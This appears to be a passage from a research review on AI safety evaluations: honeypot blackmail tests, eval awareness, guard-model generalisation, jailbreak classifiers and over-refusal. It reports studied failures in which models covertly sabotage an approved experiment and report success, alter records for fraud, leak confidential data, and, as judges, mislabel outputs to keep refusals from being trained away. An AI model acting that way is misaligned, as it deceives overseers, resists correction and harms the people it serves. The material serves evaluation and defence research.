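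Even material with no demonstrations by an assistant helped. The researchers trained base models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them ordinary chat training. None of the stories targeted the honeypots. A large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs, a Haiku model trained on such documents kept its advantage through later reinforcement learning. The 19% rate was still far above Claude Sonnet 4's rate after training on the difficult advice, though the two experiments started from different models. The result supports the view that a model can apply general principles in situations absent from its training, but the experiment tested descriptions of good character more than subtle scenarios.

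### How a near-copy can hide a fault

A honeypot test covers only a few of the situations in which an agent could do harm. Developers use it because misbehaviour there suggests that the model might also misbehave elsewhere. If a model is trained on near-copies of the test, its behaviour there can stop indicating how it behaves elsewhere.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 20% of honeypots and 20% of other high-stakes tasks. After training on near-copies of the honeypots, the rates might be 1% and 18%. The model is slightly safer, but a developer who relies on the honeypots would underestimate the remaining problem by a factor of 18. Kutasov and colleagues warn against this kind of training for this reason. They consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak, because the test then covers nearly everything that needs fixing, but blackmail in a honeypot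 is a sign of a wider failure.

Anthropic trained only two released Claude models on the near-copies, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. This fits the warning, although the models also differ in many other ways.

A low score can also depend on the model recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation. The model's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The paper gives no corresponding figure for a model that had not trained on near-copies of the scenario, so that training may not have caused the increase. Still, the measured rate of 0% understated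 how often the model would resort to blackmail if it believed the situation was real.

### New failures in the summer of 2026

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, according to Anthropic. Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for failures in new simulated deployments, with models from six developers. In most of the experiments, one model played the people and tools around the tested agent, and GPT-5.5 judged 20 runs per model. They describe four kinds of failure:

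- **Covert sabotage.** A research agent disagrees with an experiment that its team has approved. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and then reported a successful run.
- **Help with fraud.** The founder of a failing company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. Many agents altered company records for him.
- **Motivated mislabelling.** A model judges whether another model followed its instructions, knowing that developers will use the label in training. Claude judges often labelled a refusal as compliance in order to protect the refusal from being trained away.
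- **Coaching a whistleblower.** After its own attempts to contact outsiders failed, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The first three columns are counts out of 20 runs. The disclosure column counts only cases in which the model itself leaked confidential information, because Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated judge for coaching. Each mislabelling rate is based on 90 judgments.

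| Model | Covert sabotage | Altered records | Direct disclosure | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 82.2% |

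The mislabelling experiment provides the clearest evidence of motive. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the label "compliant" would count against a model, Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance also sharply reduced errors for most Claude judges, though several then often declined to give a label. Such errors matter for synthetic data in general, since many pipelines use a language model to choose training examples.

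The table does not rank the models by overall safety. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mislabelling transcripts dealt with issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A count of zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

The follow-up also does not compare the two kinds of training, because it included neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, and these models still failed in some of the new scenarios. Training on material far from the test evidently does not guarantee safe behaviour either, even if it generalises better than training on near-copies.

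### Optimising for one test or several

Training can raise a model's test score without improving its wider behaviour to match, even when nobody copies the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods and data for small open models. The agents received scores but never saw the test items. One team worked on prompt injection using a single benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

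The researchers then repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising for a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching against one benchmark also favoured methods that made models refuse too often. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, although the check required 58%.

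The agents did much better when they optimised for three to five benchmarks at once. The highest-scoring method then beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of failure in the study, which also included deception and power seeking. Some of these held-out tests were quite similar to the ones used in the search. For example, the search for power seeking used some text-adventure games from a collection, and the held-out test used others from the same collection.

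Chen and colleagues also ran broader audits, in which another model invented new scenarios and a judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores being worse. For prompt injection, one of the weakest methods on the benchmarks scored 7.8, a middling one 2.5 and the best 2.1. For deception, the middling method scored 5.4 and the best 5.7. Past a certain point, further gains on the benchmarks apparently brought little improvement elsewhere, though the researchers audited only four methods for each failure and say other explanations are possible.

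## Tests with prompts from other sources, human attackers and real traffic

The automated researchers that optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark made almost no progress on the others. A good score is therefore better evidence of robustness when the test prompts come from a source not used in development. To test this way, researchers can withhold an existing dataset from training, write new prompts, pay people to attack the system, or run it on real traffic.

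### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the first approach to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The classifiers were *linear probes*, simple models that compute a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two related datasets, which left six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless ones and six with both.

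The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The experimenter shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The test prompts are new to the classifier, but it has trained on others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
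3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was left out.
4. Repeat for each dataset and pool the scores.

Fomin measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
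| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

According to Fomin, cross-validation overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8%, about 22 times as many, when tested on a dataset it had not trained on.

Some of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. For the six with official test sets, it was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the classifier had trained only on other datasets. The results also depended on the language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in tool results, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

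Even this test can be too easy if a similar dataset remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of openly harmful requests. The probe detected about 71% of such requests when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, but only 45% when both were left out.

### Features that identify the dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. A probe gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Retraining without dataset i gives a new weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, and the feature's retention is the smallest ratio of the two over all the datasets:

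rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03, so its value as a sign of malice depended almost entirely on that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the share ranged from 14% to 56% with other thresholds.

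Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using these features, and 89.1% using the raw activations. When a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless, a classifier can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Dataset recognition cannot explain the whole gap, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

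Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, because the evidence for this is weaker than these figures suggest. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts found for Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close the gap.

### From probes to fine-tuned chat models

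Safety fine-tuning often allows the same kind of shortcut. A developer might mix a safety dataset of refusals only with a general dataset of helpful answers only, and the model can then learn to refuse based on which dataset a prompt appears to come from. The WildJailbreak model that resisted familiar attacks but often failed on DAN prompts may have learned a similar shortcut.

However, a probe can only reweight fixed activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the activations themselves. A chat model may also have learned a lot about harm in pretraining. Chat models can therefore transfer what they learn from blunt requests quite well. In the StealthGraph experiment, for example, training on 200 refusals of AdvBench prompts made a model much more robust on three other public collections. The gap that Fomin measured is a reason to test chat models on prompts from other sources, but its size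 is weak evidence of how large their gap would be.

Fine-tuned text classifiers are a closer comparison than probes, and Fomin tested two that detect prompt injection. One caught at least 99.8% of the harmful requests and indirect injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The other flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. These results don't measure how much performance the classifiers lost outside their own training sources, but they show that fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee a useful detector on data from other sources. The AgentDoG guards transferred better and kept most of their gains on trajectories from outside sources.

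### Public prompts and newly written ones

Even when a test holds out a public dataset, a finished model may already have seen it during training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, therefore tested ten guard models on both 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as research or ordinary business. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts but only 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

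Part of the drop for some guards comes from the mix of prompts. Of the public prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will do much better on the public set even if it is equally good at detecting harm in both. The published totals make it possible to estimate the detection rate on harmful prompts alone, within a range that depends on how the guard handled the ten new harmless prompts:

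| Guard model | Reported accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts detected, public | Harmful prompts detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the drop of 26 points almost disappears. The model detected few harmful prompts in either set. For Qwen3Guard-8B, a gap of more than 50 points remains. The new set is small, but Young gives it a margin of error of about eight points, which is far too little to explain that gap.

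One possible explanation is contamination: the guard may have trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. Many are jailbreaks that circulated in 2022 and 2023, so developers had time to collect them, but Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination. The other possible explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Young designed them to avoid openly harmful wording, and Golchin and Wetter found that rewording old prompts and moving them into fiction defeated most models.

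Testing the guard on new but blunt requests would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If it blocked them as reliably as the old blunt ones, memorisation would not be needed to explain its good results on the public prompts, and the disguise would explain its failures on the new disguised ones. If it failed on both the blunt and the disguised new prompts, contamination or a narrow range of training examples would be more likely.

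Some labels may also be wrong. Annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a kappa of 0.89, but one printed example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). An ordinary security officer could easily ask that, so a guard that allows it is arguably right. Young also wrote prompts in styles expected to succeed, so the set measures performance on a particular kind of subtle request rather than on new requests in general.

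Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, but a guard that is weak everywhere can also have a small drop in performance on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, yet over the whole test it caught only half of the harmful prompts and allowed two-thirds of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The detection rate on new prompts, reported with the false-alarm rate, is more useful than the size of the drop.

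### How different the test prompts are

Researchers can also measure directly whether test prompts differ from the training set. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. To compare the prompts, they trained a simple classifier on vector representations of them to tell whether each one came from the training set or a test benchmark.

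| Prompts compared with the training set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Another part of the training set | 0.503 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.978 |
| AdvBench | 0.998 |

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can hardly tell the two sets apart, as expected for a random split. The classifier easily distinguishes all three benchmarks from the training data, so they are not just more samples of the same kind.

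However, a high AUC does not show how much the difference matters. Two sets could contain the same harmful aims and still be perfectly separable because one uses questions and the other uses commands. AdvBench is also easier to recognise because it is repetitive, so near-copies of a prompt can appear in both the classifier's training and test data. A low AUC can therefore show that a test is too close to the safety training data, but a high AUC does not establish that the test requires a new kind of judgment.

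Kumar and colleagues' training and test prompts covered different mixes of harms. Categories that each had less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training set but 39% of the test prompts. The researchers compared standard training with a method that introduces easier examples first and updates the reference model between stages. The new method lowered the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones.

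Both methods used the same preference pairs for each model. Averaged over the three benchmarks and three models, the harmful response rate fell from 23.5% to 9.9% without any new prompts. A team that introduces a subtle dataset together with a new training method could easily attribute a gain of this size to the data when it came from the method. The models almost never refused the harmless prompts in XSTest, but Kumar and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones more subtly.

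### Paid attackers

Human attackers, unlike fixed prompts, can adapt to a defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built from synthetic data and then paid outsiders to attack. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another monitors the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The defence was meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

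The training data began with a list of forbidden and permitted topics, called a constitution. For example, it might forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests on both kinds of topic and possible answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals, and the pipeline then varied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles. The set also included automated attacks and ordinary harmless text. The data thus mixed blunt requests, disguised ones and harmless ones on neighbouring topics.

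Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for ten test questions and offered up to $15,000 for a success. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. None contained answers to more than five questions with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

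Human attackers also exposed problems outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier was triggered. A benchmark run on the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. The most successful reports relied mainly on weaknesses in the automatic grading.

The version that people attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the result is weak evidence about a defence that people could use. A second version, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by just 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation required by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts were automated, and no paid attackers tried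 to break this version.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers with varying amounts of data and numbers of disguises. More of either generally improved detection of held-out attacks. This is some evidence that varied training prompts help, but both the disguises and the test attacks came from Anthropic, and the experiment did not compare obvious harm with harm that the classifier has to infer.

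### A cheaper defence under attack

A year later, Anthropic tested a version that was ready for deployment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first rebuilt the 2025 design and let people attack it (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average. The researchers then replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question.

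Running a large classifier on all traffic took a lot of compute, so the later designs use two stages. A lightweight first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the chat model's own activations, much like the probes Fomin studied. OpenAI also uses two stages, though its first one screens for sensitive topics instead of jailbreaks.

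Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks did not appear in the training data. This is similar to leave-one-dataset-out testing, but with attackers held out instead of a dataset. Only about 1.4% of these attacks succeeded.

The table compares the four systems and gives their compute use relative to the rebuilt 2025 design. An attack counts as high-risk if, on more than five of eight questions, it obtained at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

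| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, and it costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the single large classifier. The saving is well established, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the old design's rate, attackers would find about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The protected chat model, the questions and the payments also changed between some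 of the tests.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if a paid programme finds none. The programme also found none against the first two-stage system, but experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Attacks adapted to a particular defence often defeat it even when it does well on fixed tests. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve recent defences in this way.

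### Refusals in live traffic

Tests on real traffic can measure how often a defence would interrupt ordinary users, which tests on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones cannot. Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, since their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Two of the intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

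The 0.05% counts every flagged query, including any that asked for help with a weapon, so the share of honest requests refused must be lower. But the system could refuse some kinds of query much more often than the average over all traffic. If a hypothetical 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the flags fell on them, the system would refuse 5% of those queries. There are signs of such a concentration. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions.

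These classifiers are good evidence that synthetic training data can produce a defence that withstands human attackers and rarely blocks ordinary users. However, they guard against only a few kinds of catastrophe, and rules about weapons are much easier to write than rules about fraud, privacy or deleting company records, so a model trained to detect every kind of subtle harm probably won't have equally low refusal rates.

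### Equal-sized caricatured and subtle training sets

None of these studies compares caricatured training data with subtle data. The WildJailbreak runs of equal size come closer, but only some of their disguised prompts require the model to infer the harm. A direct comparison would use one list of harmful aims to build two training sets, one expressing each aim bluntly and the other subtly. Both versions of an aim would have the same safe response, and each set would contain the same number of matched harmless prompts. A third set, half blunt and half subtle, would show whether the two kinds complement each other.

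The labels would also need to be equally good. Kumar and colleagues checked PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular public dataset, and found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only that a response was the safer of two. Differences in label quality between two existing datasets could easily outweigh any effect of subtlety.

The experimenter would then score every model on blunt requests, intent-stripped prompts from at least two other pipelines, new prompts from human attackers, and harmless requests from real users. The experimenter could also use leave-one-dataset-out testing on the subtle data. With subtle prompts from four pipelines, for example, they could train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each pipeline has been left out once. A gain that came only from learning a generator's style should mostly disappear on prompts from the pipeline left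 out.

Such an experiment would need more training runs than most studies in this field use. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds. On Qwen3-8B, the harmful response rates on the three benchmarks varied between runs with an average standard deviation of about four points, and in the worst case with one of 10.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d when the standard deviation between runs is σ, the experimenter needs roughly this many runs for each dataset:

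n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Detecting a difference of five points when the standard deviation is four takes about 10 runs per dataset. Several of the experiments on subtle data used only one, so their results could hide a real gain of five points or show one that does not exist.

The computing needed would still be modest. Kumar and colleagues used 450 to 600 hours on one type of graphics card for their 45 main training runs and the tests on them, so 20 similar runs would take about 200 to 270 hours. Paying human attackers would probably cost more than the computing. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its 2025 programme.
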